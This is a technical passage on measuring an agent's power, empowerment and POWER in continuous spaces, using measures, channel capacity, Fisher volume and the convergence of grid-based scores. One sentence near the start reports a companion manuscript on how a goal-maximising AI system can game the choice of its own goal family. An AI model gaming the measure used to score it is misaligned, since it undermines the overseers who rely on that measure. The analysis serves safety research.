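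Giving each part of a controllable split a quarter of the original weight would cancel the split's effect. But this requires a measure on goals, and the relabelling axiom rules out unequal weights.

The best defence is that the family of goals isn't arbitrary. *Goal Revelation* argues that human goals are few and coarse compared with the physical world, since people care whether a room is clean rather than where each speck of dust lies. A family based on what people want would give a well-defined score without further splitting. But an AI system that computes the score itself might be able to influence the family. The paper mentions a companion manuscript on how a system that maximises goal attainment can game the choice of its own goal family.

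## Is there a natural measure, or can one do without?

Every score so far requires someone to choose coordinates, a noise level or a family of goals. In an online exchange about POWER with a forum user called ofer, Turner argued that this leaves less freedom than it seems, because the way engineers build an agent already fixes the model.

### Who chooses the states?

ofer's example was a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions ever lead to the same state. The possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and with independent rewards all states have the same POWER. Something similar happens in the five-cell corridor if the agent keeps a log of the moves it attempts. In two steps it can then reach nine combinations of position and log from any cell, so its empowerment is $\log_2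 9 = 3.17$ bits everywhere and the middle loses its advantage. ofer concluded that POWER needs a well-chosen reward distribution, and added that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. A state that records the location of every atom has the same effect.

Turner replied that people can't invent states at will. An agent's program receives observations and sends out actions in particular formats, and these formats, together with the environment's dynamics, determine the decision process. For example, a skeptic might suggest that being eaten by a ghost in the video game Pac-Man leads to an astronomical number of different "game over" states, so that most goals would favour being eaten. Turner answered that this is a factual claim about how the program encodes the game, and that it is false.

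A commenter objected that choosing the format is the subjective step. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more options than death. Turner agreed that many encodings are possible, but said it is an empirical question which one an agent has. To predict what future agents will do, one would combine the dynamics with beliefs about which architectures people will build and which rewards they will use.

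For a continuous world with a digital sensor, Turner's reply does settle the grid size, because the sensor has finitely many readings. But that grid size depends on the machine rather than its situation. A more precise sensor can reverse the ranking of states A and B, as it did with noisy readings, without changing where the agent can go. The commenter's point therefore still holds whenever someone wants to know how much power a situation offers before the hardware is chosen.

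Rounding also breaks an assumption that the reply takes from Turner's argument, that the current observation and action determine the probabilities of the next observation. Suppose a robot moves forward 0.4 metres per step and its sensor rounds down to whole metres. A reading of 3 could mean the robot is at 3.1 or 3.9 metres, and the next reading will be 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Earlier readings help predict which. One can restore the assumption by treating the whole history of readings and actions as the state, but that history is a log like ofer's blog, so different sequences of actions never lead to the same state.

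Even a precise digital format has a built-in weighting. Many computers store numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, in which the numbers are denser near zero. There are about 12.6 million of them between 1 and 3 but only 5.2 million between 10 and 15. If every stored number counts as a state, the tone device has more power in its first state (1 to 3 kilohertz) than in its second (10 to 15 kilohertz). If the numbers were evenly spaced, the second state would contain two and a half times as many as the first. The architecture does determine which state has more power here, but few people would want a ranking of power to depend on it.

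### The limiting density of points

The physicist Edwin Jaynes had a general way to describe such weightings. Suppose that a continuous quantity is really one of $N$ closely spaced points, and that a density $m(x)$ describes the share of points near each $x$. If the outcome has density $f$, its entropy is approximately

$$H \approx \log N - \int f(x)\log\frac{f(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

The integral doesn't change under a change of coordinates, because $f$ and $m$ change by the same factor. This fixes the main defect of differential entropy. For an agent without noise that can reach a region $\mathcal{R}$, the largest possible value is $\log N + \log m(\mathcal{R})$, where $m(\mathcal{R})$ is the region's share of the points. $\log N$ grows without limit as the points get closer, but it is the same for every state, so the ranking of states depends only on $m$.

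The formula doesn't supply $m$. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, proposed using symmetry to remove the same kind of arbitrariness in statistics. If the weights should stay the same when someone changes the unit of frequency, for example, $m$ must be proportional to $1/f$, where $f$ now stands for frequency. This gives the logarithmic scale and ranks the tone device's first state higher. If the weights should instead stay the same when someone moves the zero point, $m$ is constant and the second state ranks higher. A household robot's state has few symmetries as clear as these, and someone must still decide which ones matter.

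### Fisher information and Jeffreys prior

A noisy sensor gives a probability density for its readings, and this provides a measure without any appeal to symmetry. Let $p(x|\theta)$ be the density of the reading $x$ when the true outcome is $\theta$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$g_{ij}(\theta)=\int p(x|\theta)\,\frac{\partial\log p(x|\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\log p(x|\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\,dx.$$

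It describes how quickly the distribution of readings changes as the outcome changes. For a position with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $1/\sigma^2$, so two positions one standard deviation apart are at a Fisher distance of 1. The corresponding volume of a region is

$$V(\mathcal{R})=\int_{\mathcal{R}}\sqrt{\det g(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which is the same in all coordinates. Statisticians divide it by its total to get a probability distribution, known as Jeffreys prior. For scoring power one needs the volume itself, since Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, point out that this division removes any trace of how precise the data are.

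The strongest argument for this volume is that it follows from channel capacity. Suppose an agent sets $\theta$ anywhere in a region $K$ with $d$ dimensions, and an observer takes $n$ independent readings. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, restate a result by Clarke and Barron about a related problem. Someone who doesn't know $\theta$ must choose one code for the readings, and wants to limit the expected number of extra symbols in the worst case. The smallest achievable excess equals the channel capacity, and for large $n$ it is

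$$C_n \approx \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\log V(K),$$

where $V$ uses the Fisher information of a single reading. The first term is the same for all regions of the same dimension, so with enough readings capacity ranks them by Fisher volume. The input distribution that achieves the capacity also approaches Jeffreys prior, a result that Clarke and Ghosal trace back to Ibragimov and Hasminsky in 1973. This volume is therefore a consequence of the noise, and nobody has to add it as a separate assumption.

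The result requires every relevant direction to be much longer than the noise. *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) shows how badly the volume can mislead when this condition fails. Abbott and Machta fitted a sum of decaying exponentials to 26 measurements. With 26 decay rates as parameters, most combinations of parameters had almost no visible effect, but their tiny widths still multiplied the volume. Jeffreys prior put nearly all its weight where these widths were largest. It pulled the estimate about 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and an experimenter who started from it could expect to learn less than 1 bit. The prior that maximises the information gave almost the same result with or without the extra parameters.

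Mattingly and colleagues give a simpler example, a cone 50 standard deviations long whose cross-section is a sphere at most one standard deviation across. An observer can detect only the position along the cone. But if the sphere has ten dimensions, half the Fisher volume lies within 3 standard deviations of the wide end.

The same thing happens in the warmed-room example, where the agent can warm the room by up to 0.1 degrees from state A and 0.01 degrees from state B. If the thermometer has an error of 1 degree and the position sensor an error of 1 centimetre, the Fisher volumes are 1,000 for A and 400 for B, so a temperature difference that the thermometer can't detect still determines the ranking. Capacity avoids this because the temperature contributes less than 0.002 bits from either state, and B ranks higher by more than a bit.

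The capacity-achieving distribution could itself serve as the measure, but when the noise isn't negligible, it usually consists of a few separate points. For example, if an agent can set a coin's bias and an observer sees one toss, the agent can convey at most 1 bit, by choosing between "always heads" and "always tails". On a track 10 standard deviations long, Mattingly and colleagues found five points. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, derived that the number of points on a long track of $L$ standard deviations grows in proportion to $L^{4/3}$, so neighbouring points eventually lie too close together to tell apart through the noise. *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* (2025) concerns the same growth.

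These points also depend on where the reachable region ends, so each state has its own set of them. No measure fixed in advance could reproduce capacity exactly, because the number of distinguishable outcomes isn't additive. Suppose the sensor's error is spread evenly over a width $w$. A track of length $w$ then has a capacity of 1 bit, or 2 distinguishable outcomes. Each tenth of that track has a capacity of 0.1 bits, or 1.07 outcomes, so the ten tenths add up to 10.7 outcomes instead of 2.

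### Phase-space volume

Physics has a measure that depends on neither sensors nor number formats. In a mechanical system without friction, each position $q$ has a matching momentum $p$, and the system's energy $H$ determines how both change:

$$\dot q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

The rate at which a small region of states spreads or shrinks is $\partial\dot q/\partial q+\partial\dot p/\partial p$, which is zero because the two terms cancel. By Liouville's theorem, a region can change shape as the system moves but keeps its volume $\int dq\,dp$. Changing the position coordinates also preserves this volume. For example, if the new coordinate doubles every distance, the matching momentum is half as large.

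Phase-space volume therefore settles the earlier disagreement between speed and energy. For the 2-kilogram vehicle, speeds from 0 to 3 metres per second span a momentum range of 6 kilogram-metres per second, and speeds from 4 to 6 span a range of 4, so the first range has the larger volume over the same stretch of track. Pairing energy with time, its conjugate variable, gives the same answer, because the faster vehicle covers a wider range of energies but spends less time on each metre.

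Conservation alone doesn't single out this measure, since multiplying it by any positive function of the energy gives another conserved measure. Friction in real machines also breaks conservation. If friction slows a trolley at a rate of 1 per second, a region of its states shrinks to 1/148 of its original area in 5 seconds. Including the molecules that carry off the heat restores conservation but creates a worse problem, because one joule of heat released into a room at 300 kelvin multiplies the volume of the microscopic states compatible with the room's condition by about $e^{2.4\times10^{20}}$. If all those states counted towards power, a box of matches would give an agent more power than access to a building. The measure also requires positions and momenta, so it doesn't apply to prices or passwords, which have no momentum.

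### Temporal distance

The time an agent needs to get from one state to another provides a common unit for metres, degrees and speeds. Exact hitting times fail in a continuum, as Ji and colleagues note, but a related quantity doesn't. They take it from a 2024 paper by Vivek Myers and co-workers. One version compares densities:

$$d(x,y)=\min_\pi \log\frac{p^\pi(s_+=y\mid s_0=y)}{p^\pi(s_+=y\mid s_0=x)}.$$

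Here $s_+$ is the agent's state after a random delay, which gets longer as the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a deterministic discrete world where the agent can stay put, $d$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ times $\log(1/\gamma)$. In a continuum with random disturbances, both probabilities become densities, and any change of coordinates multiplies them by the same factor. (One has to leave out the starting moment, when an agent that starts at $y$ is there for certain.)

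Ji and colleagues use hitting times and temporal distance to interpret empowerment. Suppose an agent in a discrete world has four skills, each of which always leads to a different state. If it picks skills at random, it needs four attempts on average to reach a particular one of these states. If it commits to the right skill, it needs one. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these numbers is 2 bits, which equals the agent's empowerment. They prove that this equality holds in general for an average over skills and outcomes, and derive a version with temporal distance for agents that carry out one skill after another. The ratio compares two ways of behaving, so it requires no separate measure on states.

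Temporal distance, however, is not enough on its own to measure the size of a reachable set. It gives the distance between points, and turning distances into sizes still requires a choice, such as how many seconds apart two states must be to count as different. It also depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can move at speed $v$ in any direction reaches a disc of radius $vT$ metres within $T$ seconds, but measured in the agent's own travel time, the radius is $T$ seconds at any speed. An agent that doubles its top speed therefore gains nothing by this measure, even though it can reach four times the area. Temporal distance is better suited to comparing places for one agent than to comparing agents.

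### Comparisons that need no measure

Some comparisons don't require a base measure. If state A's reachable set contains state B's, A has at least as much volume in any coordinates, at least as many cells on any grid and, provided the noise at each outcome is the same, at least as high a capacity. If the agent can settle at any point it reaches, A also has at least as high an average value under any reward prior. Conversely, if B can reach a point that is neither in A's set nor on its edge, a reward that peaks sharply at that point gives B the higher value. All reward priors therefore rank A at least as high as B exactly when A's set, including its edge, contains B's.

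Inclusion ranks only a small share of pairs of reachable sets. It can't rank a strip against a square if the strip is narrower than the square but longer than its diagonal, because neither fits inside the other wherever they lie. Inclusion can't even rank two spots on an open floor. Within a fixed time the agent can reach a disc around each spot, and neither disc contains the other because they have the same size but different centres.

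Inclusion is more useful for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent with unlimited time can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ but can't get back. From $s$ it can reach everything it can reach from $s'$, and also $s$ itself. The state before a vase breaks therefore ranks above the state after, whatever the measure. This covers many of the side effects that concern safety researchers, but it doesn't settle whether losing a vase is worse than losing a dish.

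For noisy channels, the statistician David Blackwell introduced a similar ordering in the early 1950s. Let $W_1(y|a)$ and $W_2(z|a)$ be the probabilities of two channels' outputs given an action $a$. The first channel is at least as informative as the second if someone could imitate the second by randomly altering the first's output:

$$W_2(z|a)=\sum_y M(z|y)\,W_1(y|a)$$

for some set of probabilities $M$ that doesn't depend on $a$. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when everyone who has to make a decision based on the output would do at least as well with the first channel, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

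Higher capacity doesn't guarantee this. The earlier channel, in which each of two actions reaches its own target 90% of the time, has a capacity of 0.53 bits. A second channel, which reveals the action 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, has a capacity of 0.6 bits. An observer who must guess between two equally likely actions is right 90% of the time with the first channel and 80% with the second. But an observer who may decline to guess, and for whom a mistake is much worse than not guessing, does better with the second, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the two channels.

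It doesn't rank the two states of the running example either. State A has gains of 10 and 0.1, so with noise of 1 metre its outcome carries Fisher information of 100 about a lengthwise action and 0.01 about a crosswise one. State B has gains of 2 and 2, so both figures are 4. Processing an output can't increase the information it carries about any action, so no processing can turn either channel into the other. Changing the noise equally in both states scales all four figures by the same factor, which leaves the states unranked. Capacity always gives a ranking, but that ranking reverses at $P=24$.

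Blackwell's ordering also concerns what an observer can infer about the agent's actions rather than what the agent can achieve. Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the ordering, even if it puts the outcomes the agent wants out of reach. For goals, the appropriate test is whether the agent can produce from A every probability distribution over outcomes that it can produce from B. This is again a test of inclusion, applied to distributions instead of points, and it leaves many pairs unranked for the same reason.

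### Shuffling rewards

Turner and colleagues use a weaker requirement, which lets them compare more pairs of states. One state's set of options need only contain a copy of the other's, meaning the other's set after some states swap places. In the simplest case, one state leads only to shutdown and another lets the agent choose between two other outcomes. Swapping shutdown with one of those outcomes turns the first set of options into part of the second.

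Their proof pairs reward priors. If the state with fewer options has more POWER under some prior, applying the swap to the rewards gives a prior under which the state with more options has more. Different priors stay different after the swap, so the state with more options comes out ahead under at least as many shuffled versions of a prior as the state with fewer. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the agent with two options does better in four of the six possible arrangements. The result holds for every bounded prior, so nobody has to choose one. But it compares only two states at a time, and the shuffles that put the first state above the second need not be the ones that put the second above a third.

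When we swap one state for another, we count them equally, however much of the world each represents. On a grid with $h=1$, the strip's 10 cells contain a copy of the square's 4, so state A has more POWER for most priors in this sense. With $h=0.1$, the square's 400 cells contain a copy of the strip's 100, so B has more. If every cell has a different reward and the regions don't overlap, the best cell lies in the strip in 71% of arrangements on the coarse grid and 20% on the fine one. The theorem is correct on both grids, but its result still depends on the list of states, even though it no longer depends on the reward prior.

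In a continuum, one has to decide which rearrangements of points to allow, and that decision determines the ranking.

| Allowed rearrangements | Square contains a copy of the strip | Strip contains a copy of the square | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one-to-one relabelling | yes | yes | tie |
| Smooth stretching | yes | yes | tie |
| Area-preserving | yes | no | B higher |
| Shifts, rotations and reflections | no | no | none |

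The first two rows are too permissive, since they would make a square millimetre equal to a square kilometre. The third is the natural counterpart of permuting equal cells. Cutting the strip into five 2-metre pieces and stacking them gives a 2 by 0.5 metre rectangle, which fits inside the square. Peter Lax showed in 1971 that permutations of small equal cubes can approximate any continuous, invertible, volume-preserving map. But which maps preserve volume depends on how volume is defined. For the tone device, rearrangements that preserve length in kilohertz favour the second state, while those that preserve length in pitch favour the first.

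The word "most" also loses its meaning in a continuous space. A finite set of states has finitely many shuffles, so one can count how many favour each side. There are infinitely many area-preserving rearrangements and no uniform probability distribution over them, much as there is none over reward functions. A single area-preserving rearrangement still turns every reward function that favours the strip into one that favours the square, and none does the reverse. This makes the two states asymmetric, but it doesn't show that a majority favours the square.

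Most of these rearrangements would also make a sensible goal strange. Thoroughly shuffling small cells turns a reward for being near a door into a reward for being in any of thousands of scattered specks. Someone who considers only goals that vary smoothly over a room has little reason to care which region is better under the shuffled goals. Allowing only rearrangements that preserve distances would keep such goals smooth, but then neither region contains a copy of the other, and the strip and the square are again unranked.

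## Do the scores converge as the grid is refined?

After choosing a measure, a noise level or a set of goals, a modeller still has to compute the score, usually on a grid. If the score converges as the grid size $h$ goes to zero, a finer grid gives a better estimate of some property of the continuous system. If the score grows without limit, or approaches the same value from every state, its value depends more on the grid than on the agent.

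Two states can be ranked even if their scores don't converge, as long as there is a cell size below which further refinement never changes their order. Such a cell size always exists when the two scores converge to different limits, but it can also exist when both diverge.

### Cell counts

If we place a grid at random over an interval of length $a$, the interval enters $a/h+1$ cells on average. A rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$ therefore enters

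$$\left(\frac ah+1\right)\left(\frac bh+1\right)=\frac{ab}{h^2}+\frac{a+b}{h}+1$$

cells on average. The first term depends on the area and the second on the length of the edge. As $h$ shrinks, both counts go to infinity and the area term dominates. The square's average count is 2.18 times the strip's at $h=0.1$, 3.67 times at $h=0.01$ and 3.96 times at $h=0.001$. The ratio approaches 4, which is the ratio of the areas. (The first table of cell counts had a ratio of exactly 4 at $h=0.1$ because its grid lines ran along the edges of both regions.)

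In $d$ dimensions, the count is approximately $\lambda(\mathcal{R})/h^d$ for any bounded region whose boundary has no volume. This condition can fail. Suppose an agent on a 10-metre track can move exactly 1 metre or exactly $\sqrt2$ metres in either direction, any number of times. The points it can reach have a total length of zero, but every interval, however short, contains one, so the count includes every cell of the track.

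If two reachable sets differ in dimension, the higher-dimensional one enters more cells once the grid is fine enough, however small the set is. The 10-metre line from earlier enters $10/h$ cells, and the 1-millimetre square enters $10^{-6}/h^2$. With 1-millimetre cells, the line enters 10,000 cells and the square enters one. The counts are equal when the cells are 0.1 micrometres wide, and below that the square's lead grows without limit, so the ranking settles only at a resolution that no robot needs.

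Graded reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues that gives less credit for states further away, has a different limit. If random disturbances give the agent's landing point a probability density, the probability of hitting a cell is roughly that density times $h^2$. The number of cells grows like $1/h^2$, so the sum of the reachabilities converges, but their average goes to zero. The average shrinks at the same rate in every state, which preserves the ranking. For an agent that acts once, with a disturbance uniform over 1 metre in each direction, the sums approach 12.1 from A and 9 from B, ignoring the discount and the starting cell. The same integrals appeared under Ollivier's goal-reaching prior.

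### Empowerment with noise

On a grid, let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the action falls in cell $i$ and the reading in cell $j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the separate probabilities of the two events. The mutual information on the grid is

$$I_h=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j}.$$

Merging cells can't increase it. For any positive numbers,

$$(p+p')\log_2\frac{p+p'}{r+r'}\ \le\ p\log_2\frac pr+p'\log_2\frac{p'}{r'},$$

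so replacing two terms of the sum by one term for the merged cell leaves it the same or lowers it. An observer who knows only which large cell a reading fell in can't learn more about the action than one who knows the small cell.

By the Gelfand-Yaglom-Perez theorem, the true mutual information is the supremum of the values computed from finite partitions, which is the smallest number that none of those values exceeds. *Entropy and dimension of disintegrations of stationary measures* (2019) uses this as the definition of mutual information. It also gives a result by Dobrushin that we don't need to try every partition, because any sequence of partitions that can eventually pick out every region is enough. Ever finer grids form such a sequence. If each grid subdivides the cells of the one before, the value never falls, so the supremum is a limit, as *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of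 product measures* (2018) explains. Gilardoni (2009), in *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences*, extends the theorem to a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

The entropies don't converge. Halving $h$ adds about 1 bit per dimension both to the entropy of the reading and to its entropy given the action, so the difference between them, the mutual information, can stay finite. *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (2024) describes this contrast.

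Reducing $h$ can temporarily lower the score if the new grid doesn't subdivide the old one. Suppose one action gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another gives readings spread evenly between 1 and 2. Cells of width 1 separate the two actions perfectly, so the score is 1 bit. With cells of width 0.4, one cell runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A fifth of all readings fall in that cell and don't show which action was taken, so the score drops to 0.8 bits. At most one cell can straddle the boundary, so the loss is never more than $h$ bits and vanishes as $h$ goes to 0.

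The theorem concerns a fixed distribution over actions. It extends to empowerment, which uses the best distribution, because we can take the supremum over action distributions and the supremum over partitions in either order. Empowerment computed with binned readings therefore never exceeds the true value and rises to it as nested grids get finer. If the modeller also restricts the actions to a grid, the score still converges as long as nearby actions lead to similar distributions of readings.

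The table shows this for the strip and the square, with an error spread evenly over 0.1 metres in each direction. The grid lines start at the lowest possible readings. The last column uses the same grid without noise.

| Grid size $h$ | Bits with noise: A, B | Bits without noise: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46, 3.17 | 3.46, 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 4.39, 4.64 | 4.39, 4.64 |
| 0.1 | 7.66, 8.78 | 7.66, 8.78 |
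| 0.01 | 7.66, 8.78 | 13.29, 15.29 |
| 0.001 | 7.66, 8.78 | 19.93, 21.93 |

While the cells are at least as wide as the error, the agent can aim each reading so that it lands within a single cell, and the noise doesn't lower its score. Once the cells are as narrow as the error, the noisy scores have reached their limits, and refining the grid further only spreads each reading's possible values over more cells.

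The grid drops out of the answer, but the noise doesn't. With an error of 1 metre, the limit still puts A ahead.

### Empowerment without noise

If the outcome copies the action exactly, a grid with $N$ cells on each axis has all its probability in the $N$ cells along the diagonal. If that probability is spread evenly, the score is $\log_2 N$ bits, which grows without limit as the grid is refined. In the continuum, the pair of action and outcome always lies on a line, but it would lie there with probability zero if the two were independent. *Gelfand-Yaglom-Perez Theorem for Generalized Relative Entropies* also covers this case, assigning an infinite value when one distribution gives positive probability to a set that the other gives zero.

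The ranking by noiseless empowerment still converges as the grid is refined, since each score is the logarithm of a cell count. In the running example, the gap between the scores approaches $\log_2 4=2$ bits.

Ji and colleagues prove a similar divergence for skills, which are ways of behaving that an agent commits to at the start. In their construction, each of $K$ skills takes the agent straight to a state unique to that skill, where it stays, and an observer looks at a random time. The agent is still at its starting state with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case the observer learns nothing. Otherwise the observer learns the skill. The information is therefore $\gamma\log_2 K$, or 9 bits for 1,024 skills at $\gamma=0.9$. If the skills form a continuum, we can divide them into $n$ segments for any $n$, so the information is at least $\gamma\log_2 n$ for every $n$ and is therefore infinite.

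If there are finitely many action sequences, a state's score can't exceed the logarithm of their number. Suppose the agent has 100 actions in each state. From A they lead to points every 0.1 metres along the strip, and from B to a 10 by 10 array of points 0.2 metres apart. At $h=1$ the points occupy 10 cells in the strip and 4 in the square, so A scores higher. At $h=0.2$ they occupy 50 and 100, so B scores higher. At $h=0.1$ and below, every point has its own cell and both states score $\log_2 100=6.64$ bits. The scores converge, but the limit doesn't help rank the states, as was also true of the pendulum without noise.

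### Independent rewards

With independent uniform rewards and a free choice among $N$ cells, POWER is $N/(N+1)$. As $h$ shrinks, POWER approaches 1 at every state from which the agent can reach a region of positive area.

Turner and colleagues prove a result that explains the ceiling. No state's POWER can exceed the expected reward of the best state in the model, and a state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. With enough cells, the best reward in even a small region is almost as high as the best reward anywhere.

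Independent Gaussian rewards have no upper bound, so the score diverges instead. The expected maximum of $N$ independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 appears to have no closed formula for general $N$, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), but it grows like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a more precise version:

$$\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi-2\gamma_E}{\sqrt{8\ln N}},$$

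where $\gamma_E\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. For 10,000 cells, the first term alone gives 4.29, the full expression gives 3.87, and the exact value is 3.85.

The next table compares these two priors with the one Ji and colleagues use, in which a cell's reward has variance $1/b$. The reference distribution $b$ is uniform over a 20 by 20 metre hall, so each cell's reward has variance $400/h^2$.

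| Grid size $h$ | Uniform rewards: A, B | Gaussian, variance 1: A, B | Gaussian, variance $1/b$: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909, 0.800 | 1.54, 1.03 | 31, 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.9901, 0.9975 | 2.51, 2.97 | 500, 590 |
| 0.01 | 0.99990, 0.999975 | 3.85, 4.18 | 7,700, 8,400 |

All three priors end up ranking B above A, because the score increases with the number of cells. But the size of the gap between the scores depends on the prior and the cell width, so it has no fixed meaning. Under the uniform prior, the gap shrinks roughly like $0.75h^2$. With Gaussian rewards of variance 1, it also goes to zero, but so slowly that it is still about 0.16 when the cells are 10 nanometres wide. Under the $1/b$ prior, the gap grows without limit, while the ratio of the two scores approaches 1.

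The $1/b$ scaling does work for an agent that can't pick a single cell. Suppose the agent always lands at a random point of a 1-metre square around its target. Its expected reward is an average over $1/h^2$ cells whose rewards each have variance $400/h^2$, so the average has variance 400 at every resolution. The expected maximum over all targets also converges, so noise again keeps the score finite.

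Correlations between neighbouring cells don't necessarily prevent divergence. Independent rewards are the worst case, in that the expected maximum of any $N$ Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. But *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Hartigan, 2013) shows that the maximum of a correlated sequence grows at the same leading rate if the statistical pattern is the same throughout and some new randomness enters at each step. So if neighbouring cells on a track have a correlation of 0.9 at every resolution, the expected maximum still diverges. To prevent this, the modeller must fix the correlation distance in metres instead of cells, so that neighbours become nearly identical as the grid gets finer. The smooth random rewards with a length scale $\ell$ have this property.

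### Rewards with a limited slope

A fixed prior over Lipschitz rewards, which change by at most $L$ per metre, gives a score that converges. *Convergence of discretization procedures in dynamic programming* (Bertsekas, 1975) showed that the grid solution converges to the continuous solution for bounded problems with this kind of regularity. A policy computed on the grid also becomes nearly optimal in the continuous system.

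For the error to shrink in proportion to $h$, the dynamics need to be regular too. Suppose that when an agent takes the same action from two positions, the distance between the results is at most $\kappa$ times the distance between the starting points. After $t$ steps the two paths are at most $\kappa^t$ times as far apart, and the discount reduces the weight of that step to $\gamma^t$. Adding up the differences in reward gives a slope for the optimal value of at most

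$$L\sum_{t=0}^\infty(\gamma\kappa)^t=\frac{L}{1-\gamma\kappa},$$

provided that $\gamma\kappa<1$. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) proves this bound for random dynamics, using a distance between probability distributions.

A grid treats all points of a cell alike. Two points in the same square cell are at most $\sqrt2\,h$ apart, so their values differ by at most the slope times $\sqrt2\,h$. This error can recur at every step, which adds a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) derives the resulting bound for a single cost function, and averaging it over a reward prior $\mathcal{D}$ in the plane gives

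$$\left|V^*_{\mathcal{D},h}(s)-V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\right|\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[L_R]\,\sqrt2\,h}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\kappa)},$$

where $V^*_{\mathcal{D},h}$ is the average optimal value on the grid and $L_R$ is the slope of the reward function $R$. The prior therefore needs a finite average slope. Independent rewards don't have one in the limit. Two neighbouring cells with independent uniform rewards differ by 1/3 on average, so the typical slope is $1/(3h)$, which cancels the $h$ in the bound.

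To build the finite model, the modeller must average rewards and transitions over each cell, with some weighting of the points inside it. This weighting is another base measure, but it does not affect the limit, because the same error bound holds for every weighting. With smooth goals, the measure on goals is the only one that still affects the limit.

The random linear goals from the running example show how fast the scores converge. If each cell's reward is the average over its points and the grid is aligned with the edges, the best cell is the one in the best corner. Its centre lies $h/2$ short of the corner in each direction, so both scores are too low by $0.798h$.

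| Grid size $h$ | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.95 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 3.99 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 4.02 | 1.59 |
| limit | 4.03 | 1.60 |

On a fine enough grid, these scores rank A above B, but the cell counts rank B higher. Refining the grid further can't resolve that disagreement, because the two kinds of score converge to different properties of the region.

The general bound is much larger than the actual error in this example. For an agent that collects the reward of its chosen position at every step, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=1$, the actual error at $h=0.1$ is about 0.8, while the bound is 17.7. The gap between the two states is 24.3 on this scale. The bound alone guarantees the ranking only when the cells are narrower than about 7 centimetres.

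Greater accuracy can require much more computation. In *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988) study a state that is a single number between 0 and 1, with Lipschitz rewards and transition densities. The discretisation error is of order $h/(1-\gamma)$, where $h$ is the cell width, so an agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ closer to 1 needs a finer grid. Their method starts on a coarse grid and uses each solution as the starting point for the next finer one. Halving the error takes about four times as much arithmetic, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth. *CORL* (2012) restates a later theorem of theirs for several dimensions, in which $h$ must again shrink in proportion to the error, so halving the error in six dimensions takes 64 times as many cells.

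Convergence can be very slow if the dynamics separate nearby states too quickly. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives an example in which each step doubles the agent's distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1, and the reward equals that distance. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and has a value of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that starts at 1/1024 reaches 1 after ten steps and has a value of about 3.9. Halving the starting distance delays its arrival at 1 by one step and lowers its value by about 10%. Halving the width of the cells near 0 therefore reduces the variation in value within the first cell by only about 10%.

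*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* also proves convergence in such cases, but without a rate. The result requires bounded, continuous costs and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state and action. A drone that crashes on contact with a wall violates the second condition if its motion is exact, because an arbitrarily small change in its path can decide whether it crashes. Random gusts with a smooth density restore continuity by making the probability of a crash change gradually. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) extends error bounds of this kind to unbounded state spaces, where a finite grid must have at least one infinitely large cell.

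A finer grid often comes with shorter time steps. Turner and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in either direction with certainty in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per second. Shorter steps bring $\gamma$ closer to 1, but the agent needs more of them to cover the same distance. If we add up the limits for each step, two places five seconds apart can differ in POWER by at most about 0.05 at any resolution. This holds for every prior over rewards between 0 and 1, so large differences in POWER require either long journeys or moves that the agent can't reliably undo.

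### Refining the grid and removing the noise

Modellers sometimes both refine the grid and shrink the noise towards zero, and the order of these limits can change the result. Suppose the sensor's error is three times as wide in each direction around state B as around state A. If we first remove the noise on a fixed grid, empowerment becomes the logarithm of the cell count, and refining the grid then puts B ahead by 2 bits, as before. If we refine the grid first, we get the true capacity of each noisy channel. Shrinking both errors in the same proportion then puts B behind by $\log_2(9/4)=1.17$ bits, because its region has four times the area of A's but each distinguishable outcome takes up nine times as much area.

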